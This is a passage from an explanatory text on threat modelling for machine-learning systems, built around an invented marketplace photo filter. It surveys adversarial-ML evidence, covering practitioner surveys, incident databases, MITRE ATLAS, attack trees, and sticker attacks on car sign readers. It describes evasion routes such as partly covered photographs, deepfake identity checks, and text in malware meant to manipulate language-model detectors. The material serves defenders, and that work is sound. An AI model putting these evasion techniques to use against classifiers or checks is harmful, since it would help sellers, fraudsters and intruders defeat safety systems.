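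A missed knife isn't necessarily an attack either, because the filter misses some banned goods even when nobody is trying to fool it. The order of a seller's uploads is better evidence. If the filter rejects a photograph and ten minutes later the same account uploads another of the same knife half under a towel, the seller is trying to evade the filter. The staff can see this only if the site keeps rejected photographs and links them to accounts.

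### What researchers assume and what practitioners report

Logs record only what people have already tried against one system. Research covers many more attacks, but researchers don't choose which ones to study by how often attackers use them. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 52% covered evasion. Experiments used images in 63% of the papers, compared with 5% for malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on a real system, 89% covered only neural networks, and 27% made no mention of costs.

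The researchers stress that no single paper is wrong to make these choices. But someone who relied on this literature would think the typical attacker targets a neural network that classifies benchmark photographs.

Surveys of practitioners can help check a threat model, but the earlier ones, which Apruzzese and colleagues summarise, mostly recorded attitudes. In 2020, most respondents at 28 companies did not know what to say about attacks on machine learning. In a 2022 study, hundreds of practitioners gave their opinion of countermeasures, and they generally asked why they should bother.

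In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked survey participants whether a third party could access their training data, submit inputs, see the outputs or obtain the model itself. The anonymous survey had 43 questions and ran between April and July 2023. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups for people who work with AI. About half of the 271 participants had models in production, and 201 answered every question. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind published attacks, using existing literature reviews on six kinds of attack.

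All six kinds of attack were possible against some of the participants' systems. Of the participants, 32.8% let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the outputs, and 25.1% gave them no access. Research on tampered models also matched practice fairly well. Some of these papers assume that the victim takes a model from someone else and trains it further, and 48.1% of participants did so.

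Other assumptions overstated what attackers can do. An evasion attack with perfect knowledge of the model requires access to both the model and its inputs, and only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders both. When Grosse and colleagues no longer required access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of participants took that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider could most easily tamper with it.

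Query limits tended towards extremes. More than a third of participants allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of the 11 evasion attacks in the comparison needed. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works against a system with no limit. In total, about 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries.

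Most participants also worked with smaller inputs than researchers usually study. Just over half reported between 10 and 1,000 numbers per input, fewer than a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph contains. Results on images may not carry over to such systems, though this would not be a problem for the invented marketplace.

The survey's participants came mostly from Europe and North America, and they could report only the access they knew about. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all. A developer may therefore believe that outsiders can't obtain a model when anyone with the app could extract it. The survey also did not measure how many outsiders used their access. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between participants' knowledge of AI security and how much access they allowed, so a defender can't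 assume that a knowledgeable team has already restricted access.

For a single system, talking to a few people who work on it can reveal more than a survey. Moderators know which tricks keep coming back, and engineers know whether the phone app contains a copy of the filter. The reasons people give can be as useful as the facts. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when many attacks that are more common already get past detectors. On this account, criminals could compute gradients if they needed to, but they now have little reason to.

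### What incident databases and threat reports show

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that then held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. The searches probably missed some cases, since a journalist writing about sellers who trick a photo filter is unlikely to use either term. Even so, the results don't suggest that many cases are known.

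Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared nine collections of reported incidents and flaws as they stood in June 2024. The largest collections had over 1,000 entries but covered AI harms of every kind or ordinary software flaws. ATLAS had 22 case studies, and a collection of anonymous reports specifically about AI security had 32. The paper observes that AI security incidents do not seem to be widespread, but it also gives reasons why a collection might miss them. Most collections rely on news stories and research papers, few accept reports directly from the people affected, and a company may regard the details of its model as a trade secret.

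A collection can also make attacks look more common than they are. Bieringer and colleagues count vulnerabilities and the results of red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to test it, as incidents. ATLAS includes both incidents and exercises but labels each case as one or the other. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists ATLAS among the sources on how attackers operate in practice, which is true only of the cases labelled as incidents. Threat reports can mislead in the same way. CTID (2024), a MITRE centre that works with companies, used ransomware hidden inside an image-recognition model as an example of a threat, but researchers at the security company HiddenLayer had put it there.

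*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, sorted into ten groups. The largest group, scams and impersonation, has 27. No group is specifically for people who get past a classifier, so a defender has to read individual entries. The scam group includes an entry about a network that used "cloaking" across 15,500 domains. Cloaking usually means showing a harmless page to automated checkers and the real one to victims, in which case the detector never receives the input it was built to catch. A group on public-sector power and civil rights includes an entry about Discord, where automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

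The totals are a poor guide to trends. Atherton counted 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026. The count later rose to 148, but many of the newer entries concern older events, so harm did not necessarily increase by a third. For example, many entries come from Kosovo because Atherton decided to search local news there and work backwards. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports, comes with a similar warning that voluntary reporting biases its data and that users should treat any trend as indicative.

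### Whether real attackers compute gradients

ATLAS rates the evidence behind each technique, so it offers the most direct test of the claim in the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been part of a real attack.

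In the July 2026 edition, MITRE rates changing an input by hand, through trial and error, as realized. It rates three computational techniques as only demonstrated: optimising the input with full access to the model, optimising it through queries, and transfer attacks. It also rates attackers' use of existing attack software as realized, but that category includes tools that weren't designed for attacking AI, so the rating doesn't show that criminals are running researchers' gradient code.

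The claim still holds, then, for documented attacks. This doesn't show that gradient-based attacks never happen, because nobody can report an attack that nobody noticed, and it is as hard in ATLAS as in the phishing study to tell a computed change from a lucky guess. Recent papers that repeat the claim add less support than their number suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), about systems that watch network traffic for intruders, says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. The paper's own argument is that intruders lack the opportunity, because they can't see the gradients of a deployed detector, such detectors are not built to answer outsiders' queries, and the properties of network traffic constrain one another, so an intruder can't change them freely.

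Real attackers depend most on machine learning when they try to get past identity checks. In one ATLAS case, criminals had to pass a tax authority's facial recognition. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS records, they used a virtual camera app to feed computer-generated video to a program that expected a live camera. This let them impersonate a victim and send invoices through the tax system. MITRE puts the losses at more than $77 million.

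Tools for such attacks are also for sale. In October 2024 the security company Cato Networks reported a tool called ProKYC, which produces fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. ATLAS labels this an incident, but the record mainly describes what a buyer could do with the tool, so it is better evidence of a market than of successful fraud. Atherton's list includes a more recent case, in which a group in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes in April 2026 to change the phone number linked to a businessman's Aadhaar, India's national identity record.

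These attackers use sophisticated models, but they don't need to know anything about the gradients of the model they are deceiving, because a generated face passes by looking like the right person. Their action space includes creating a new input that meets the check's conditions and using a virtual camera to get around the assumption that the video is live. Testing the face recogniser with small perturbations would reveal neither weakness.

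Attackers have also begun experimenting with attacks on detectors that use language models. PromptRiskDB records that in June 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing text meant to manipulate such a model. Writing this kind of text doesn't require computing gradients either.

Documented attackers rarely optimise an input against the particular model they want to fool, but they do buy software that other people have built with machine learning. This matters for predicting future attacks, because only one person has to work out how to optimise photographs against a popular filter before thousands of sellers can pay for the result. AI agents may make that first step easier. A defender can also prepare for an attacker who searches without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection about real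 attackers by considering one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

### Ranking the attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest judging the likelihood of an attack from what the attacker would gain and what it would cost them, and then combining that likelihood with the damage to get the risk. With the evidence above, this becomes a short procedure:

1. Write one line for each combination of attacker, goal and method. A seller with two methods gets two lines.
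2. Next to each line, note the best evidence for it: the system's own logs, a real attack on a similar system, a demonstration by researchers, or only an argument that it could happen.
3. Estimate how often the attack will occur. Use counts from the logs where they exist, corrected for how the staff chose the sample. Otherwise, judge from the attacker's likely gain and effort.
4. Estimate the damage that one success would do.
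5. Rank the lines by likelihood and damage together, and write down what new evidence would move each one.

ATLAS can help with the second step. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts techniques by the strength of the evidence, and reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. But these evidence ratings cover attacks on AI systems in general, so a technique that attackers have used somewhere may still be unlikely against a particular site.

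Suppose the invented marketplace also asks new sellers for a selfie video and compares it with an identity document. Its list might begin like this, with all the judgements invented:

| Rank | Attacker and method | Best evidence | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller who photographs banned goods again, partly covered | Own logs | High | High |
| 2 | Banned seller who returns under a false identity with a generated video | Real attacks elsewhere | Medium | High |
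| 3 | Competitor who reports honest listings as fraudulent | Own logs | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Seller who computes a small change to a photograph of banned goods | Demonstrations | Low | High |
| 5 | Competitor who spreads doctored product photographs | Demonstrations | Low | Medium |

The second line doesn't involve the photo filter, so the staff would have missed it if they had considered only attacks on that model. The seller in the fourth line stays on the list because a knife sold this way does as much harm as any other. The staff would move this seller up if someone began selling a tool for beating photo filters, as ProKYC's makers did for identity checks, or if the same faint pattern turned up in photographs from unrelated accounts.

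## Mapping the whole system around the model

The staff of the invented marketplace have to look at everything around the photo filter to find attackers such as the banned seller with a generated selfie video. Computer security engineers have long had methods for this, and most also work on systems that contain a trained model. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the field has no single agreed procedure.

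### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

Engineers commonly begin with the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting. The marketplace's assets include buyers' safety, honest sellers' listings, the identity documents on file, and the filter with its training photographs. Reviewers' time is also an asset, because the filter already flags 10,940 photographs a day, and a competitor who doubled that number would delay every honest seller in the queue.

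The next step is a data-flow diagram, a drawing of the people, programs and data stores in a system, with arrows for the data that passes between them. In words, the invented marketplace's diagram looks like this:

1. The seller's phone app sends a photograph to the upload server.
2. The server makes a small copy and passes it to the filter.
3. The filter returns a score. A publishing rule combines the score with the account's sales history, then publishes the listing or holds it.
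4. A reviewer approves or rejects each held photograph.
5. Buyers see the full-size photograph and can report it.
6. The staff retrain the filter every month on reviewers' decisions and confirmed reports.

The engineer then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data passes from someone the defender doesn't control into a part of the system the defender relies on. Photographs cross one between the phone and the server, and buyers' reports cross another. The phone app is on the seller's side of the boundary because a determined seller can modify it, so a check that runs only in the app offers little protection. If the staff built the filter on a pretrained model from outside, that model crossed a boundary too.

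Even this simple drawing shows two weaknesses that testing the filter alone would miss. First, the filter judges the small copy, while buyers see the original. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a published attack on this kind of step, in which preprocessing changes what a picture shows, so the attacker succeeds even though the model correctly labels the picture it receives. Second, the monthly retraining gives sellers and buyers a slow way to change the filter itself.

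### STRIDE and what a learned component adds

STRIDE is a list of six threat types that Microsoft engineers drew up in 1999. An engineer considers each type at every program, data store and arrow in the system diagram.

| Threat type | What the attacker does | Example from the invented marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A banned seller opens an account with a generated selfie video |
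| Tampering | Alters data or code | An intruder changes the labels on stored training photographs |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | A seller blames a hacker, and the site has kept no login records |
| Information disclosure | Learns something secret | An error message reveals the filter's score |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | A competitor floods the review queue with false reports |
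| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers meant for others | A seller obtains a reviewer's right to approve listings |

A knife photographed half under a towel doesn't fit the list well. The seller uses a genuine account and the ordinary upload form, and nobody has altered any code. The filter isn't malfunctioning either, since it misses 5% of banned goods on a normal day. Someone could file the photograph under elevation of privilege, because the seller publishes something that the site forbids, but that label wouldn't have helped anyone to foresee it. For each learned component, the staff should therefore also write down:

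- which inputs the model gets wrong even though they have a valid form, and who can supply them
- who can influence the training data, the labels or a pretrained model
- what an outsider can infer from the outputs about the model or its training data
- what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong.

Some standard defences are also harder to apply to machine-learning systems. One is to reject or clean invalid inputs, as a web form does when it strips out characters that could trigger a database command. For photographs or speech, there is often no simple rule for deciding which inputs are invalid. Evtimov and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and had full access to the internals. They found that the checks in front of the models were more improvised and less robust than the models themselves. Developers also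 had less data for building these checks. A standard collection for detecting fake voice recordings contained 18,000 utterances, compared with more than 65,000 in a collection for recognising spoken words.

Updating the models was also difficult. A company can usually patch ordinary software as soon as it has a fix, but a new model may disrupt other programs that depend on the pattern of the old one's outputs. Some of the systems stored those outputs, so engineers had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had processed enough data. Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the classifier unchanged and adding separate guards that engineers can replace quickly. In the marketplace, one such guard could compare each small copy with its original and hold any photograph whose content seems to change.

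### An attack tree for the marketplace filter

An attack tree, a method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts from the attacker's goal and divides it into steps. At some points the attacker needs all of the branches, and at others any one will do. For a seller who wants to sell a banned item through the invented marketplace, the tree might look like this:

- The seller needs all of the following:
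  - **An account that can sell.** Any one of these will do:
    - open an account under the seller's own name
    - open one under a false identity with a generated video
    - buy or steal an established seller's account
  - **A listing that tells buyers what is for sale.** Any one of these will do:
    - try ordinary photographs until the filter passes one
    - photograph the item partly covered
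    - compute a change on a substitute model that also survives the shrinking step
    - prepare a picture that looks harmless once the server shrinks it
    - persuade a reviewer that a held photograph shows permitted goods
    - bribe a reviewer
    - replace an approved photograph through an edit page that doesn't run the filter again
    - show a closed box and name the item in a code word that buyers know
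    - send the photograph to buyers in a private message
  - **Enough time** for a buyer to find the listing before someone reports it.

Only the first three of the nine ways to create the listing depend on the model making a mistake. The small-perturbation setting covers part of one of those three.

The tree also shows how much an improvement to the filter is worth. Suppose the staff spend six months halving the filter's miss rate to 2.5%. The chance that a seller with ten ordinary photographs gets at least one through falls from 40% to 22%, if the attempts are independent. But if the edit page doesn't run the filter, a seller who knows this gets the photograph online every time, whatever the filter's miss rate, so the staff should repair the edit page first.

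### What the catalogues and the law decide

A tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of, so the staff can compare theirs with ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. ATLAS groups the techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim, and includes countermeasures and case studies. MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. EC-Council, which trains security staff, counts 170, probably including sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter report that recent additions cover language models and agents, so the staff of a photo filter can skip many of them.

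CTID (2026) applied the catalogue to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human supervision. The team matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and identified chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. In the marketplace's tree, every route requires an account, so the account is a chokepoint. A better account check makes all nine kinds of listing harder to post, including those that never involve the filter. Analysts can use ATLAS to find branches like these, but no public catalogue will include the fact that one site's edit page skips the filter.

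*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards agency NIST as AI 100-2, can give the staff a shared vocabulary. Its taxonomy covers the main types of learning method, the stage of a model's life at which an attack happens, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and possible countermeasures. Consistent terms help teams compare their threat models, but a team can use the terms correctly and still prepare for the wrong attacker.

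The duty in the EU's AI Act that deals most directly with adversarial examples covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples in the broad sense of "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

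Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which a provider can hardly describe without a threat model. It sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or list of attacks to test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the provision and try to align its legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

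The article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it, citing late technical standards among the reasons. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A filter for banned goods isn't obviously one of these uses, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the invented marketplace.

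### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam. Many research papers assume that a spammer faces one classifier, which examines a post and immediately reveals its decision. Facebook instead uses four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, whether or not they are logged in. It blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time.
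2. The access layer checks whether whoever wants to post obtained permission legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts, though attackers also use stolen access tokens.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from ordinary users', such as acting unusually fast or having odd patterns of contact with other people.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for instance with neural networks that recognise nudity or hate speech.

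The layers share information. If an account looks suspicious at the access layer but the evidence is too weak to block it, the activity layer may allow that account fewer actions. A separate response step decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may produce different responses at different times. This makes it much harder to improve an attack through trial and error.

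If four layers each stopped half of all attempts independently, only about 6% would get through, but real layers aren't independent. For example, a spammer who hijacks an old account with a normal history has a better chance of passing both the access and activity layers. The case study describes how the defence works but gives no success rates, so we can't tell how effective it is. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that complexity doesn't guarantee robustness, and the phishing detector that simple edits confused also had several components.

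The first three layers also do little to stop prohibited content from otherwise ordinary users, such as the gun sales that Apruzzese and colleagues mention. The marketplace has the same problem when a long-standing seller lists one banned knife. The seller isn't a bot, has a genuine account and behaves normally, so catching the listing depends almost entirely on the filter and the reviewers.

### A threat model for every component

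Apruzzese and colleagues propose that a threat model state the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy for every component. An attacker with perfect knowledge of a model but zero knowledge of the preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system. The defender should also specify what the attacker can read, what the attacker can change, and whether the system returns a label, a score or nothing at all. For a seller of banned goods on the invented marketplace, the result might begin like this:

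| Component | Goal | Knowledge | Capabilities | Likely strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Pass as an honest seller | Limited: the site lists the documents it needs | Submit documents and a video | Use an existing account |
| Photo filter | Get a low score | Close to zero: sees only whether the listing appears | Submit any photograph | Cover part of the item |
| Publishing rule | Avoid review | Limited: sellers exchange tips | Build up a sales history | Sell harmless goods first |
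| Reviewer | Win approval | Limited: the rules on banned goods are public | Choose the photograph and description | Call a combat knife a kitchen tool |
| Edit page | Change an approved listing | Limited: sees that changes appear at once | Replace the photograph | Swap it after approval |

The publishing rule deserves as much attention as the models around it. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program code that combined several models' outputs, and that making each model more accurate didn't remove them. Suppose the marketplace publishes anything from an account with 100 good sales unless the filter rates the goods as almost certainly banned. Even if sales history is a good guide to honesty and the filter is accurate, a patient seller could make 100 good sales and then easily publish banned goods that the filter rates as only probably banned.

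Errors can also spread when one model works on another's output. Evtimov and colleagues explain that if the first model fails to stop an invalid input, the second receives data unlike anything it was built for and may behave unpredictably. That behaviour can reveal information that helps an attacker. Their paper reports experience without counting flaws, so it can't show how common each kind is.

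The same examination also found a strength in whole systems. Even with thorough knowledge of the software and the models, the researchers seldom succeeded at their first attempt. They recommend making attacks more laborious, for example with several models that check one another or a lockout after repeated suspicious inputs. An attacker who has to put an object in front of a camera has far less control over the input than one who can send an image file directly to the model and set every pixel. The researchers noticed that in video, such objects often fooled a model in some frames but not in others, which a defender could treat as a sign of attack.

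### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Tests on cars show how much the rest of a system can change an attack's success rate. Knocking down a stop sign is easier than doctoring it, but many researchers have tested doctored signs on models alone, so their results can be compared with those from cars.

An early test suggested that the attacks carried over well. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) designed speed-limit signs to make a car read a different limit. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, kept the roughly 100 that most reliably fooled a second classifier, and printed a hand-picked selection of those. About 40% of these heavily selected signs fooled the sign reader of a single production car, and they did so on almost every lap. That figure includes signs that made the reader freeze for about a minute.

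In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested stickers meant to hide signs from four commercial car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers rebuilt three published attack methods and ran each against two substitute models, giving six attacks per function and 30 combinations in all. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

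In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any run. In the other two, they worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks on research models. Those figures also didn't predict which method would do best. The method with a published rate of 89.8% never worked on a car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successful combinations.

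Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. That function resisted the other four attacks but failed every time against these two. The 6.67% average, which includes other cars, is therefore a poor guide to the risk for that car's owner, because an attacker who found out which sticker worked could use it repeatedly.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. Wang and colleagues explain that a complete set of tests already took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a much longer one. They estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every sale by five brands,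 while they tested only one car model from each of four.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in how cars store the signs they detect. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds. These cars apparently store a sign's type and position until they pass it.

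To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To fake one, the attacker needs only a single success. In the terms of an attack tree, hiding requires all of the branches and faking requires any one. If an attack works with probability p at each of m independent moments, then

> chance of hiding a sign = p^m
>
> chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

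An attack that rarely works at any one moment can be more likely to succeed overall than one that usually works. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time must work at every chance, so it succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. A fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

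| Success at each moment | Hiding, 5 moments | Faking, 5 moments | Hiding, 20 moments | Faking, 20 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% | Almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 59% | Almost 100% | 12% | Almost 100% |

All of these figures assume, unrealistically, that the moments are independent. The sticker and the light stay the same as the car approaches, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If every moment had the same outcome, the 90% sticker would hide the sign 90% of the time and the 10% fake would succeed 10% of the time. The real rates in the 20-moment examples probably lie between these and the ones that assume independence.

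Wang and colleagues use 2 to 5 moments in their example, because a sign is usually visible for at least 2 to 5 seconds at normal speed and a car can store it within one second. Their test drives were much slower. At 5 mph a car takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 metres, so at one chance per second it gets roughly 20 chances to detect the sign. At 30 mph it would get about three, and the 90% sticker would hide the sign through all three 73% of the time. If memory was the main obstacle to the attack, the slow driving made the stickers look less dangerous than they would be in traffic.

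The road tests don't establish that this memory protected the cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that failed had it. Stronger evidence comes from printed attacks that Wang and colleagues tested outdoors on research models, at distances of up to 30 metres. The researchers multiplied the success rates at different distances, which also assumes independence, and averaged the results over several speeds and memory times. For transfer attacks that hide a stop sign, this calculation lowered the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%.

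A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly at a single distance. One method, used with perfect knowledge of the model, hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but its estimated success rate with memory included was only 6.6%. For another method, the researchers estimated that transfer attacks would hide a sign 12.4% of the time and fake one 64.2% of the time. They didn't try fake signs on the commercial cars, so the second estimate is untested there.

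No memory rule is best against both attacks. If the car stored a sign only after detecting it at two of the 20 moments, the weak fake's chance of working would fall from 88% to 61%, but the sticker's chance of hiding a real sign would rise from 12% to 39%. The carmaker has to decide whether a missed stop sign or an imaginary one is more dangerous, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

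The marketplace faces a similar choice about whether to keep a record of rejected photographs. If it doesn't, a knife seller who tries ten photographs has a 40% chance of getting one through. If one flagged photograph sends everything else from the account to a reviewer, the seller has to get past the same filter at the first attempt, and the chance falls to 5% unless a reviewer makes a mistake. But an honest seller who uploads ten permitted photographs has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, so the site shouldn't close accounts automatically.

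## Stating what the attacker can change

A seller on the invented marketplace may submit any photograph in which a buyer can recognise the goods, but a testing program can't check whether a buyer would recognise them. The staff therefore need rules that a program, or a person with a checklist, can enforce on every test input. Such rules are fairly easy to write when the attacker controls the model's input directly, but much harder when the attacker handles real objects and the system computes the input from them.

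### Real objects and the numbers a model receives

The problem space contains the objects an attacker can alter, such as files, road signs and web pages. The feature space contains the numbers that the model computes from them. For an uploaded photograph the two are nearly the same, since anyone with an image editor can set each pixel. An Android malware detector may turn each app into a long list of ones and zeros that record which permissions the app requests and which system functions it calls. An attacker can calculate which entries to flip, but then has to build an app that produces exactly those entries. Changing a one to a zero may mean deleting code the malware needs, such as the code that steals passwords. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat this inverse feature-mapping problem as the main obstacle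 to attacks on software.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task in three ways. Let x₀ be the original features, x̂₀ the altered ones, H(x) the label that the model gives to x, t the label the attacker wants, and D a measure of distance. An unconstrained feature-space attack may change any number:

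> minimise D(x₀, x̂₀) such that H(x̂₀) = t.

A constrained feature-space attack must also obey the rules of the domain, written Ω. If X_Ω is the set of feature lists that satisfy those rules, the task becomes

> minimise D(x₀, x̂₀) such that H(x̂₀) = t and x̂₀ is in X_Ω.

A problem-space attack starts from a real object z and applies a sequence T of alterations from the set the attacker has available. With φ for the feature mapping, |T| for the number of alterations and γ for the conditions that the finished object must meet, the task is to

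> minimise |T| such that H(φ(T(z))) = t and T(z) satisfies γ.

All three versions require the attack to succeed and minimize the size of the change. The small-perturbation setting instead fixes the size of the change and maximizes the damage. Malware authors don't need to keep their changes small, so Pierazzi and colleagues leave size out of their own formula. Their attacker pushes the model as far as possible towards the wanted label while keeping the object realistic.

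### Rules for network traffic

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Suppose a detector looks for botnets using three numbers: how many connections a computer makes, the bytes sent per connection and the total bytes sent. An infected computer makes 10 connections of 500 bytes, or 5,000 bytes in all. An unconstrained attack might discover that the detector accepts 10 connections, 500 bytes per connection and a total of 5,600. No traffic could produce those numbers, because

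> total bytes = connections × bytes per connection.

An attacker who wants a total of 5,600 bytes has to send 560 on each of the 10 connections, or make 14 connections of 400 bytes. Either way, a second feature changes too, and that change may make the detector more likely to flag the traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. If the attacker aims for a change δ, the model receives x + δ + η, where η is whatever else had to change to keep the object valid. For software, the attacker usually can't calculate η in advance and has to alter the program to find out.

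Other rules fix a value that the attacker can't influence, set a range (a network packet has a minimum size) or require a whole number. A constrained attack can enforce such rules. FENCE, the attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues use for botnets, groups related features into families, changes one feature in a family and recalculates the others. They compared it with PGD, the many-step gradient attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. All the FENCE examples satisfied the known rules for this traffic, and none of the PGD examples did.

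An input can satisfy every written rule without matching any real object, because whoever wrote the rules may have missed some. The alternative is to build an attack on real objects for each domain. *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks against models that read database tables, reports that no known method does this across domains. Researchers keep designing new attacks even for closely related domains.

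### Four conditions for a realistic object

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify about any problem-space attack.

**Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. In one attack on Android malware detectors, the attacker only adds code, which avoids breaking the malicious part.

**Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the paper defines the condition through a set of tests that both versions must pass.

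**Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one. This often needs human judges.

An alteration is **robust to preprocessing** if automatic steps other than the model don't undo it. One earlier attack added permissions to an app's list of requests, but a defender could remove them by looking for permissions the app never uses.

To meet all four conditions, Pierazzi and colleagues took working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones. Using a collection of about 170,000 apps, they evaded both a leading detector and a version of it hardened against attack. Altering each app took a few minutes on average.

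The conditions don't bind every attacker equally. For a knife seller, plausibility matters only if a reviewer looks at the photograph. The formal version of the preprocessing condition is also too strict for photographs, because it requires the object to come through unchanged. Shrinking changes nearly every photograph, and the seller needs only that the filter still makes its mistake afterwards. For the invented marketplace, the four conditions could become these checks:

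| Condition | What the seller can or must do | Check on each test photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Move, turn or partly cover the item; change the light; crop or edit the file | The tester used only a phone and a free editing app |
| Preserved semantics | Let a buyer see what is for sale | Four out of five people shown the photograph name the item |
| Plausibility | Nothing, unless the site holds the listing | For held listings only, a reviewer approves the photograph |
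| Robustness to preprocessing | Get past the server's shrinking step | The tester uploads through the real form |

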